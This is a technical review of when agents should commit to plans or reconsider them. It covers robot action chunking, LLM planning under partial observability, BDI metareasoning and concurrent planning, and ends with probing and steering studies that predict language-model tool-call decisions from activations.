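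In a small simulation in the same paper, a demonstrator moves along a line of 11 positions and pauses at the middle one until it has been there for five steps. Without noise, a policy that executes ten actions at a time reproduces the distribution of pauses exactly. When each forward move fails with probability 0.4, executing one action at a time works best. When the probability is 0.2, an intermediate horizon of five actions is the best of the six tested.

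#### Keeping consistency while choosing more often

Bidirectional decoding is designed to combine closed-loop execution with the consistency of executing a whole block of actions. At every step the policy generates several candidate blocks, 16 by default, and scores each one on two criteria. Backward coherence measures how close the candidate is to the block the robot chose at the previous step, with less weight on actions further in the future. Forward contrast favours candidates that resemble the output of a well-trained version of the policy and differ from that of an undertrained version. The robot executes the first action of the block with the best score, then repeats the process.

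Liu and colleagues tested this on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped object into a target position. The success rates for one type of policy, VQ-BeT, were as follows, in per cent.

| Execution | No added noise | Noise level 1.0 | Noise level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Closed-loop | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Closed-loop with bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

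Noise reverses the ranking of the first two rows, as the analysis predicts. Bidirectional decoding improves closed-loop execution at every noise level, but without noise it is still almost ten percentage points below ordinary open-loop execution. Across seven simulated tasks with another type of policy, the method improved success by 32% relative to plain closed-loop execution, but this does not show how much better it is than a well-chosen block length. The method also roughly doubles the computing time per step.

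Liu and colleagues acknowledge that backward coherence can also prolong a mistake. If an object has moved and made the earlier block a poor choice, backward coherence still favours candidates that resemble that block. Forward contrast is meant to counteract this.

Adaptive chunking, developed by So and colleagues, varies when the robot updates its block. They noticed that a newly computed block tends to resemble the old one while the arm is moving or carrying something, and to differ from it when the task requires precision, as in grasping. Precise movements leave little room for alternative strategies, so replanning during them is less likely to make the robot switch strategies. The robot therefore replans when the benefit of reacting outweighs the loss of consistency, and otherwise continues with the old block.

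So and colleagues combine adaptive chunking with self-guidance, which runs the policy on both the current state and a slightly older one, then pushes the result away from what the older state would have produced. Backward coherence instead pulls the new block towards the old one. An ordinary diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. So and colleagues report that their two methods together outperform such a policy by 23.25%, and outperform bidirectional decoding by 12.27% with one-sixteenth of the computation. These figures do not show how much adaptive chunking contributes by itself.

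The arm keeps moving while a policy computes its next block of actions, so the new block can start in a different place from where the old one has taken the arm. Real-time chunking fills in the new block so that it joins up with the old one. Zeng and colleagues object that all methods of this kind make the robot less reactive, because they tie new actions to old ones. In their view, these methods can shorten the execution horizon, but another setting then controls in its place how far the robot sticks to its earlier choice.

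### Long blocks as a substitute for memory

The most common explanation for the success of long blocks is that they limit compounding errors. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes a larger mistake, and so on. A policy that chooses less often has fewer chances to go wrong this way. Zeng and colleagues argue that another cause usually matters more. Human demonstrators act on what they remember, while most policies receive only the last one or two frames.

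A demonstrator is Markovian if its action depends only on the current state, and non-Markovian if its action also depends on the past. Someone who pauses to line up a part before inserting it is non-Markovian, because the scene looks the same throughout the pause while the person keeps track of how long it has lasted. Suppose the demonstrator always pauses for ten steps. A policy that receives only the current frame is trained on ten identical frames per pause, and the demonstrator moves on after only one of them, so the policy learns to move on with probability 1/10 each time it chooses. Its pauses still average ten steps, but about 12% last longer than twenty steps and 4% longer than thirty. A policy that outputs the whole pause as one block of actions reproduces its length correctly.

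To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator and kept the type of policy the same. They used four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped object, fitting a gear, and completing chores in a kitchen. Each policy received 2 frames and predicted 15 actions, and they tried execution horizons from 1 to 15. With human demonstrations, success rose with the horizon, then fell. With Markovian demonstrations from a program, success was highest at or near a horizon of 1 and declined almost steadily as the horizon grew.

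Human and programmed demonstrations differ in many ways, so this comparison alone does not show that memory is responsible. To test this on the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues made the programmed demonstrator's actions depend on hidden history. It held some stages for up to 16 steps, repeated alignment movements a number of times that the policy could not observe, and followed offsets chosen at the start of each run. With these changes, an intermediate horizon again worked best.

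The failures at short horizons also fit the explanation. In the table-leg task, the robot hovered over the leg and repeated valid alignment movements without ever grasping it. In the kitchen, it approached the light switch, turned abruptly towards a knob and collided with it. Each movement resembled something in the demonstrations, but the policy had no record of which one it had already begun.

#### How much compounding errors contribute

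Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding errors directly, again on the table-leg task. If these errors were the main reason to use long blocks, reducing them should make short horizons work better. They trained policies on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 demonstrations, because more demonstrations cover more situations. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the Markovian demonstrator did best with a horizon of 4. From 200 upwards, adding data favoured short horizons only slightly.

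In their other test, they trained each policy further on corrections, in three rounds of 40. To make the corrections, they took runs in which the policy had failed, marked the moment to intervene, and recorded how the demonstrator would continue from there. Results shifted slightly towards short horizons with the Markovian demonstrator but not noticeably with the non-Markovian one. The non-Markovian result is hard to interpret because the corrections contained the same hidden pauses and repetitions as the original data. The corrections could have reduced compounding errors while reinforcing the ambiguity that makes long blocks useful.

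Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that long blocks helped on another task even with a Markovian demonstrator and no randomness. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small, or that keeping only the successful runs of a demonstrator that succeeded about 70% of the time had made the data non-Markovian, but they did not repeat the experiment. They have strong evidence that hidden history can make long blocks necessary, and weaker evidence on how much compounding errors contribute in general, because they tested that on only one task.

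#### Giving the policy more history

If long blocks make up for missing memory, a policy with more memory should do well without them. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 2 to 20 frames of history for the table-leg task, using 200 human demonstrations. The best horizon was 6 with 2 frames of history, and 1 or 2 with 16 or 20 frames. The other three simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

This fits the inequality of Liu and colleagues, whose analysis covers policies with short histories. For such policies, a longer block helps partly because it was chosen using earlier states that have since dropped out of the shorter-block policy's input. A policy that takes in enough history still has those states when it chooses again, so the longer block loses this advantage.

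Using more history also requires more data. With 200 demonstrations from the programmed non-Markovian demonstrator, policies with long histories still did poorly at horizons below 4. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best of them succeeded 93.2% of the time at those horizons, compared with 90.6% for the best policy with 2 frames of history and a horizon of 6. Long blocks of actions were therefore a fairly good substitute for memory in that task.

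Zeng and colleagues also tested two tasks on real robot arms: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small plastic bag. The table gives the percentage of successes in 20 trials at horizons of 2, 4 and 8 actions.

| Frames of history | Pill, 2 | Pill, 4 | Pill, 8 | Slip, 2 | Slip, 4 | Slip, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
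| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

With 2 frames of history, the robot does best when it executes 8 actions at a time, and with 8 frames it does best when it executes only 2. Going from 2 to 8 frames at the shortest horizon raises success from 50% to 90% with the pills and from 60% to 85% with the slip. The gain over the best short-history setting is smaller, at 18 successes instead of 15 with the pills and 17 instead of 16 with the slip, and could easily be chance. Success at the shortest horizon falls again at 12 frames, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the extra data that longer histories require.

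If a robot does not respond to a moved object until it finishes its current block of actions, it may have a long horizon because its policy has no memory of earlier steps. Shortening the horizon without adding history would make the robot respond sooner, but could also leave it hovering over the table leg.

### Aggressive and conservative language models

A language model can also plan several steps ahead or choose one step at a time. Developers often decide this implicitly when they set up the agent. A ReAct agent chooses again after every action, while other designs have the model write a complete plan first and repair it when something goes wrong. Each call to the model takes time and costs money, which is again a reason to choose less often.

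*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches when an agent lacks some facts it needs. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the simulator rejects an action. A conservative agent relies on facts it has been given or has observed. These are usually not enough to plan all the way to the goal, so it plans as far as a subgoal, such as entering an unexplored room, and extends the plan from there.

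For each approach, Huang and colleagues tested two ways of producing the plan. In the first, the model acts as a planner and writes the actions itself. In the second, it acts as a formalizer and describes the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional planning program then works out the actions.

The researchers ran 100 problems in each of two simulated environments. In Coin Collector, the model knows which of nine rooms it is in and which one holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. In a simplified version of ALFWorld, the agent has to move a household object from one container to another in a five-room home without knowing the layout or where things are. Common sense can help in ALFWorld, since some objects are more likely to be in a bedroom than in a dining room. Coin Collector has no such regularities, so the researchers gave some of the aggressive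 agents ten statistics as priors, or information about what is likely before the agent has looked. One statistic was that a particular room lies directly east of another 86% of the time.

The following results for planners in Coin Collector are averages over the three models tested (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). The last row shows a hybrid that starts aggressively and turns conservative after a set number of failed attempts.

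| Planner | Problems solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no priors | 99% | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with priors | 100% | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Hybrid, with priors | 100% | 1.05 | 2.87 |

With informative priors, the aggressive planners made about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones but had many more actions rejected. Without priors, they saved only about 13% of the calls and failed almost three times per problem. Both the number of calls saved and the number of failures grew with distance. When the coin was two moves away, conservative planners needed about 3.1 calls and aggressive planners with priors about 1.8. At five or six moves, the conservative planners needed about 6.6 calls and the aggressive ones about 3.9, while the aggressive planners' failures rose from 0.8 to 2.9 per problem.

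Planners had similar results on ALFWorld. With DeepSeek-Flash, aggressive planning averaged 3.81 calls and 2.83 failed attempts per problem, compared with 5.69 and 1.33 for conservative planning. Formalizers did much worse, and conservative execution did not reduce their failed attempts. With the same model, the conservative formalizer solved 63% of problems and failed 11.6 times on average, while the aggressive one solved 75% and failed 10.7 times. Huang and colleagues think the difficulty of the environment most likely caused these failures.

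#### What happens between choices

An aggressive agent resembles a bold Tileworld agent that replans after certain events, but its trigger comes late. In Coin Collector, each planned move includes a direction and the room it should lead to, and the simulator moves the agent in that direction. In 809 of 3,953 rounds (20%), an aggressive agent entered a different room from the one in its plan but continued with the plan. The simulator rejected a later action in 805 of those rounds. Continuing usually delayed the discovery of the error by one step.

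The delay occurs because the system does not call the model to choose again until an action fails. This differs from a model that receives feedback and does not use it. The system could avoid the delay without calling the model after every step by comparing the room it has entered with the room named in the plan and stopping if they differ.

#### How the models use priors

Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat priors nearly as facts. Their evidence is from the aggressive formalizers, whose PDDL files show which connections they assumed. When the researchers supplied priors, the assumed connections matched the priors more often, and the formalizers relied most on the statements with high percentages.

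The format accounts for some of this, because ordinary PDDL can only list a connection as present or absent. The model must record an 86% chance as a yes or a no, and yes is the better guess. The plan can still be much less reliable than any one connection in it. If it depends on four independent connections that each hold 83% of the time, all four hold at once only 47% of the time.

The failures of Gemini-3-Flash are better evidence of rigidity. With priors, failed moves that contradicted something the model had been told or had already observed rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some cases the model observed that a high-probability connection was absent, then put it back into its file. The format does not explain this, because the observation had already settled the question. The other two models showed no such rise, so the evidence is limited to one model in one environment.

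#### When aggressive planning is worth it

Huang and colleagues recommend choosing a level of commitment by weighing extra calls against failed actions. On the averages in the table, moving from the aggressive planner with priors to the hybrid adds 0.34 calls and avoids 0.48 failures, which is worthwhile if avoiding a failure is worth more than about 0.7 calls. Moving from the hybrid to the conservative planner adds another 1.50 calls and avoids 1.01 failures, which raises the threshold to about 1.5 calls. The aggressive planner may be the best choice for an agent browsing a website, where it can undo a wrong click, but the conservative planner is clearly the best choice in a laboratory where a wrong step ruins a sample.

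Without priors, the case for aggressive planning is much weaker. It makes 0.58 fewer calls than the conservative planner but has 2.76 more failures, so it is the better choice only if a failure is less than about a fifth as bad as an extra call.

The hybrids were less dependable for formalizers. With priors, DeepSeek-Flash failed 2.24 times per problem as a hybrid that switched after failures, largely because it lost track of which room the agent was in. It failed 2.03 times when aggressive and 1.59 times when conservative. Another type of hybrid let the model choose how far to commit. As planners with priors, these hybrids behaved almost exactly like aggressive planners, averaging 1.39 failures and 2.48 calls.

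Two features of the experiment favour aggressive planning. First, Huang and colleagues calculated the priors from the same problems they used for testing, so the priors were accurate. They did not test misleading priors, and an agent that treats priors nearly as facts would presumably do worse with them. Second, the conservative agents never received the priors, because the researchers count any use of unobserved information as a form of commitment. The 40% saving therefore combines the benefits of having the information and planning further ahead. An agent that used the priors only to choose which room to explore first, and still checked each connection before relying on it, might keep part of the saving with fewer failures. Huang and colleagues leave that test to future work.

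## When reconsidering a plan is worth its cost

An agent with a fixed execution horizon reconsiders its plan after a set number of steps, whether or not anything relevant has happened. It could instead estimate before each step whether reconsidering is worth the time. Computer scientists call this metareasoning. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a widely used version around 1990, which treats a computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks like any other.

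### The value of a computation

Schut and Wooldridge use Russell and Wefald's method to fill in the "reconsider" function of the BDI loop. At any moment the agent has a default action *a*, which is the next step of its current plan. A computation *d* might lead it to choose a different action, *a_d*. The value of the computation is

*V*(*d*) = E[*U*(*a_d*) − *U*(*a*)] − *C*(*d*).

*U* is the utility of an action, E is the average over the possible results of the computation *d*, and *C*(*d*) is the utility lost to the time *d* takes. The agent runs *d* if its net value, *V*(*d*), is positive, and otherwise takes the default action. A computation that doesn't change the agent's choice of action only wastes time.

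If the delivery robot's door has a 60% chance of being locked, walking on takes an expected 23.2 steps and the detour takes 16. Thinking that is certain to find the detour therefore has a benefit of 7.2 steps. If that thinking takes as long as 3 steps, its value under the formula is 4.2. If the same amount of thinking finds the detour only half the time, the expected benefit is 3.6 and the value is 0.6, so thinking is still barely worthwhile.

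To calculate a computation's value exactly, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that could follow it. Russell and Wefald avoid this with two assumptions. Under the "meta-greedy" assumption, the agent looks only one computation ahead and picks the one with the highest immediate benefit. Under the single-step assumption, the agent values each computation as though it would act immediately afterward.

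These assumptions can stop an agent from reconsidering its plan when it should. Suppose the robot needs two look-ups to find the detour, and each takes 1 step. The first would show that a west corridor exists, and the second that the corridor leads to the room. Neither look-up alone would change the robot's route, so each has a value of −1 and the robot does neither, even though the two together would take 2 steps and save 7.2.

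In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald concede that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Their program for the board game Othello used it anyway and soundly beat a program that ran alpha-beta search, a standard method for looking ahead in games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

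Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, examines what happens without such shortcuts. In Lin's model, the agent thinks by choosing an action that does nothing else, and the world may change in the meantime. Solving the metareasoning problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than solving the original planning problem, but an agent with enough time to do that could solve the original problem in less time. It would also have to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, which is a further metareasoning problem, and so on without end.

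Lin assumes that the agent will never think again after the current step, although it can, because it repeats the calculation at every step. Lin tested this method on a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells with winds that push the agent. In a version where the agent stayed still while it thought, the method did better than simple rules such as thinking for a fixed time at the start, whatever the penalties for thinking and acting. It did poorly in a version where the wind moved the agent while it thought, usually away from the goal. In that version, thinking for one to three steps at the start and never again was close to optimal. Looking several computations ahead did not help in these experiments, because prediction errors accumulated.

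### An agent that sets its own level of commitment

Schut and Wooldridge tested the approach in the simplified Tileworld, where an agent scores by reaching holes before they disappear. They reduced the choice of computations to one, which is to deliberate about which hole to head for. Let *D* be the distance to the current target, *A* the average distance from the agent to a cell on the grid, and *N* the number of holes that the agent expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent keeps walking if

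*D* < *A*/*N*,

and otherwise reconsiders. The right-hand side is a rough guess at how far away the nearest new hole is. With an average distance of 10 and 2 new holes, it is 5, so the agent continues if its target is 3 steps away and reconsiders if it is 8 steps away.

The remaining distance and the threshold both shrink as the agent walks. Suppose one new hole appears per step on average and the agent sets out for a target 8 steps away. After one step it has 7 steps left and the threshold is 10, so it continues. After two steps it has 6 left and the threshold has dropped to 5, so it reconsiders. If a new hole appears only every fourth step, the threshold never falls below the remaining distance, and the agent reaches its target without reconsidering.

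Schut and Wooldridge's experiments used a 20 by 20 grid, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps. They varied how long the agent took to make a plan (0, 1, 2 or 4 steps) and how fast the world changed, from 1 tick per agent step to 80. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks, which is 3 to 12 agent steps in the fastest world. They compared the adaptive agent with a bold agent and a cautious one.

When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored higher than the other two at every rate of change. The bold agent outscored the cautious one in slower worlds, but the cautious agent moved ahead when the rate of change reached about 28 ticks per step. As planning time increased, the adaptive agent's score approached the bold agent's, and the two were similar at a planning time of 4. The cautious agent's score fell the most.

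Schut and Wooldridge argue that the adaptive agent still outperforms the bold one when planning takes a long time, because it makes far fewer moves for a similar score. Making fewer moves is an advantage if each move uses fuel or wears out a motor. But the Tileworld score doesn't deduct points for moves, and an agent that spends more time planning has less time left to move.

#### Why commitment fell when planning became expensive

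Schut and Wooldridge also measured how much of each plan the adaptive agent carried out before replanning, on a scale from 0 for a cautious agent to 1 for a bold one. This figure fell as the world changed faster, as one would expect, but it also fell as planning took longer. The second result is odd, because each reconsideration then takes more time and the bold agent does better than the cautious one.

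Their explanation is that more can change while an agent is making a longer plan, so replanning early becomes more attractive. This is a reason for the benefit of reconsidering to rise, but it does not show that the benefit rises by more than the cost. The agent's rule cannot settle this, because it compares *D* with *A*/*N* and does not subtract planning time. The general formula has a term for that time, but the Tileworld version leaves it out. Longer planning therefore affects the decision only by letting more holes appear, which always favours reconsidering.

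Including planning time could reverse the decision. In the example with a threshold of 5, adding a planning time of 4 steps would raise the threshold to 9, so an agent 8 steps from its target would keep walking. Schut and Wooldridge did not test such a rule. Their finding describes how their agent behaves and is weak evidence that agents should be less committed when planning takes a long time.

#### What the comparison leaves out

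The bold agent in these experiments kept walking toward its target even after the target had vanished. Kinny and Georgeff had found that a bold agent did best when it replanned at that point, but Schut and Wooldridge did not test such an agent. Their adaptive agent could see the whole grid, but it decided when to reconsider from the average rate at which holes appeared, not from the holes themselves. Schut and Wooldridge also supplied that rate in advance and kept it constant. The results are good evidence that an adaptive rule beats reconsidering at fixed intervals when planning takes no time, but they don't show that it beats replanning in response to a well-chosen event, such as the target vanishing.

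Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, asked how far an adaptive BDI agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. They compared an agent running Schut's code with policies computed from a Markov decision process. Such a policy lists the best action for every possible situation, so an agent that has one never needs to reconsider. But a Tileworld of 4 by 4 cells has about a million situations, and one of 7 by 7 has about 10^16, so Simari and Parsons had to approximate, in one case by considering only the three nearest holes.

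On a 7 by 7 grid, the best approximate policy beat the BDI agent even when replanning took the agent no steps. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better in slowly changing worlds and was never worse, even though making each plan took it 2 steps. Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations crude. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent needs commitment and reconsideration because it cannot work out in advance what to do in every situation, and that in a small enough world it may do better without them.

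### What should trigger reconsideration

An agent can avoid much of this calculation by watching the conditions its plan depends on. If a planned route goes through a door, the agent checks whether the door is open and replans if it is closed. Schut and Wooldridge describe one version, the rationale-based monitoring of Veloso, Pollack and Cox, in which the agent treats a change in any feature of the world that matters to its plan as a reason to replan. They note that the right features to monitor depend heavily on the domain.

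In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) simulated a robot called Milou that had to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. A navigation program plans the route and scores its adequacy from 0 to 1 ten times a second. The score depends on how good the route looked in advance, whether its preconditions hold, and whether the robot's current behaviours conflict. A separate belief-desire-intention (BDI) program decides which room to visit next.

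Milou sets off for A, the nearer room, and finds the door closed. The score drops to 0, and the navigation program plans another route through a corridor cluttered with boxes. This route is possible but poor, so its score is only 0.2. The low score leads the BDI program to reconsider the goal, and it sends Milou to B first. When Milou returns to A, the door is still closed. No other room is left to visit, so the BDI program reconsiders again and keeps the goal, and Milou takes the corridor.

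Parsons and colleagues deliberately delay the signal to the BDI program so that the navigation program has time to find a new route. The robot reconsiders its choice of goal only if the new route is also poor. A score with intermediate values makes this possible, since a simple report that room A was still reachable would not have led the robot to change the order of its visits. The example is a single simulated run, with no other design for comparison. It also shows a limit of monitoring assumptions, because the BDI program cannot detect opportunities, such as a newly opened door that offers a shortcut.

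#### Conclusions that go out of date

Plans also depend on conclusions the agent reached earlier. Suppose a simulated fighter pilot counts the nearby aircraft, finds that the enemy has more, and chooses a defensive attack. One enemy aircraft then flees, which makes the numbers equal. Under its rules, the agent should now switch to an offensive attack. But it has stored the old count as an assumption, and it will continue the defensive attack unless something removes that assumption.

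Wray and Laird (2003) address this with dynamic hierarchical justification, described in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*. They built it into Soar, a general framework for agents that divide tasks into subtasks. Whenever the agent stores an assumption inside a subtask, the software records the facts from higher-level tasks that it depends on. If any of those facts changes, the software deletes the whole subtask and its conclusions, and the agent chooses again from the current facts. In the example, the agent starts a new count.

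The standard version of Soar recorded only the facts that had led to the subtask. Programmers had to write extra rules to remove assumptions that depended on anything else, and they could easily miss a case. Wray and Laird compared the two versions on a block-stacking task and in a flight simulator. In the simulator, a lead aircraft patrolled and intercepted enemies while a second aircraft, the wing, followed it. The table gives averages per run.

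| Agent | Rules applied, standard | Rules applied, dynamic | Computing time, standard | Computing time, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacker | 720 | 856 | 413 ms | 392 ms |
| Lead aircraft | 2,438 | 2,064 | 1,683 ms | 1,030 ms |
| Wing aircraft | 16,540 | 6,321 | 12,576 ms | 2,175 ms |

The block stacker made 62% more decisions with the dynamic version because picking up a block changed a fact that the current subtask depended on, so the agent had to select the subtask again. The extra decisions were wasted effort, although computing time did not rise. The wing's large improvement came partly from better triggers and partly from storing steering commands where every subtask could see them. In the standard version, different subtasks sometimes issued the same command.

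Automatic interruption also made the lead aircraft slower to launch missiles. Once an enemy was in range, the agent took 0.27 seconds to launch with the standard version and 0.95 seconds with the dynamic one, because small changes in the situation kept interrupting the launch and the agent aimed again each time. Wray and Laird report that no enemy escaped as a result, but the same behaviour could do harm in a task with less time to spare. Their solution is to let the agent copy the facts it needs at the start of a launch and work from those copies, so that later changes don't interrupt it. The designer has to identify in advance which subtasks need this treatment.

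Stopping a task partway can also cause problems. A cook who has to take an injured child to hospital should turn off the stove first, but an agent that deletes the subtask "cook dinner" may leave it on. Wray and Laird therefore have the agent keep a record of unfinished work outside the subtask. They also suggest having the agent deliberate when a fact changes, instead of deleting the subtask at once. The agent could then apply the value-of-computation formula only after a relevant change, which would avoid both constant calculation and automatic restarts.

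### Repairing a plan or replacing it

Once an agent has decided to change its plan, it can repair the old one or make a new one. Most of the old plan may still be good, but tracking which parts to keep can take a lot of time and memory. Wray and Laird's first design recorded the reasons for each assumption separately and removed only the assumptions that a change had affected. In a flight simulator, an agent using this design took at least twice as long to run as the original agent. Its memory use also kept growing, because the software had to keep old assumptions in case it needed to restore them. Wray and Laird abandoned the design in favour of deleting whole subtasks.

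Which method wastes less depends on whether the assumptions in a subtask depend on the same facts. If they do, a change will usually invalidate them together, so keeping separate records doesn't help. If they don't, deleting the subtask throws away conclusions that are still valid. Wray and Laird argue that a well-designed division into subtasks keeps related assumptions together. That would make replacing the subtask reasonable, but the argument relies on the skill of the person who divided up the task.

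Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan is not provably more efficient than planning from scratch. It can be harder if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, because it then has to find a plan that works and also show that no other working plan keeps more. Reuse may still be faster on the problems that agents usually meet.

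In 2006, Maria Fox, Alfonso Gerevini, Derek Long and Ivan Serina compared repairing an existing plan with replanning from scratch. They measured stability, meaning how few actions differ between the old plan and the new one. In their experiments, repair produced more stable plans than replanning and could also find them faster. Stability is valuable when others rely on the plan. If a second robot is waiting behind a particular door, a new route that still uses that door saves that robot from replanning too.

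Repairing an old plan is still a form of commitment to it. A planner that starts from the old plan may keep a roundabout route that made sense only because of an obstacle that is now gone. An agent with no others to coordinate with gains little from keeping its plan stable, so it has more reason to plan from scratch if it has time.

### Acting before the plan is finished

So far, the agent has had a complete plan to follow while it decides whether to reconsider. Under a tight deadline, it may have to start acting before it has a complete plan. This gains time, but the first action can rule out some of the plans it is still considering. Even a reversible action may do this, because reversing it also takes time.

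*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the choice with a traveller who must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes. A train leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22. There is an 80% chance that it stops next to the terminal; otherwise, the traveller will also need a ten-minute bus ride and will be late. Finding out where the train stops takes 8 minutes of planning. Calling a taxi takes 2 minutes, the drive takes 20, and paying takes 1 or 10 minutes with equal probability. Working out the taxi plan takes 4 or 8 minutes, also with equal probability.

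A traveller who insists on a complete plan before leaving cannot take the train, because it departs before the planning ends. The taxi works only if planning takes 4 minutes and payment is quick, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The best policy is to plan the taxi trip for 4 minutes, take the taxi if the plan works out, and otherwise board the train and finish planning on the way. This succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. Most of the gain comes from boarding early, since taking the train without considering the taxi would succeed 80% of the time.

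In the general model, an agent has several partial plans, each with its first actions chosen and the rest still to be found. For each plan, it knows how likely the search for the remaining actions is to finish by a given time, and how likely the resulting plan is to meet its deadline. At each moment the agent decides which search to continue and whether to carry out an action, aiming to maximise the probability of reaching the goal in time. Carrying out an action eliminates every partial plan that doesn't begin with it.

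Elboher and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even if the agent knows the latest time the rest of each plan can start. In that case, there is always an optimal policy that is "lazy", meaning it postpones each action as long as possible without missing the deadline. Waiting keeps the other partial plans available while the search continues. The problem also becomes easier if the first parts of the plans are short, or if all the plans allow the same delay.

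The faster methods proposed for the general case give up the guarantee of an optimal result. For each partial plan, Max-LET schedules the actions as late as possible and works out how best to divide the computing time around that schedule. It then selects the plan with the highest chance of success. Demand-execution first chooses which search to continue and acts only when further delay would make that search too late.

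The tests used problems derived from the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Methods that finished planning before acting did worse as time pressure grew, while those that could act early coped much better. Under severe time pressure, versions of Max-LET had some of the highest success rates, and one of them ran in less than a second. Demand-execution succeeded slightly less often but was orders of magnitude faster. Each setting had only 10 problems, and the methods received accurate probabilities, which a working planner would have to estimate.

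#### Acting on uncertain estimates

Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, built a planner that can start acting before it finishes planning. They found that its estimates of success were a serious problem because they can be far off early in a search. In ordinary planning, a bad estimate wastes a little computation, but here it may lead the agent to take an action it cannot undo.

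The revised model includes the value of information, since further search can improve the estimates as well as find a plan. Even a version that looks only one computation ahead is too slow to use during planning, so the planner follows a simpler rule. It takes an action only if it has explored enough plans that begin with that action and if acting now raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set margin. If an action looks promising but the planner has explored it too little, the planner concentrates its search there before committing.

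Coles and colleagues tested the planner on tasks from a robot logistics competition and varied the simulated speed of the computer. When the computer was slow compared with the deadlines, the planner that could act early solved more problems than one that had to finish planning first. The advantage shrank as the computer became faster. Coles and colleagues expect that waiting for a complete plan could be better on a fast enough computer, because acting early may commit the agent to a poor choice. They suggest using the planner on space probes, whose processors are much slower than those on Earth.

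An agent that starts acting before its plan is finished also has to decide how much of that plan to commit to. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* points out that most methods for searching under time pressure fix this amount in advance. Richard Korf's RTA* always commits to a single action, while later methods such as LSS-LRTA* commit to the whole path they have found so far. The paper explores letting the agent decide during planning, with the option to keep searching before it takes any action.

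## How to tell that a language model has already decided

A planner that searches through partial plans records them, so a programmer can look up which actions it has committed to. A language model keeps no such record, and its chain of thought may compare two options at length after the outcome is settled, or include a confident answer that the model later drops. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a decision that do not depend on the model's own account. They use the word "commitment" for four different measurements, which can give different results for the same piece of reasoning.

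| What researchers measure | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Whether a classifier can predict the choice from the model's internal activity before the model writes any reasoning | How much information about the coming choice is already present |
| Whether the answer changes when they cut the reasoning short at successive points and ask for an answer | When the answer the model would give stops changing |
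| How similar the model's internal activity is across repeated runs on the same question | How consistently the model behaves on that question |
| How often the answer is right if the model stops now, and how often if it continues | Whether more reasoning would help or do harm |

### Predicting the choice before the reasoning starts

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in a series of layers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations.

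In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each question in the main set, When2Call, comes with a list of tools, which may be empty. The model can call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it cannot help. A second set, BFCL, poses a similar choice. They recorded what each model did and trained the probes on its activations from just before the first token of reasoning.

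They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model calls a tool than to a random case where it does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, AUROC dipped, but it was close to 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning agreed with the one made at the end in over 80% of cases.

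These scores show that the choice is predictable, which can be true before the model has made it. For example, if the list of tools is empty, a probe can correctly predict that the model won't call a tool just by detecting the empty list.

Steering tests whether the activations influence the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the model's average activations before reasoning in cases where it called a tool, and subtracted the average from cases where it did not. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations should push the model towards calling a tool, and subtracting it should do the opposite. They report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the questions. The results at the strongest settings, with 100 cases for each figure, were as follows:

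| Model and questions | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

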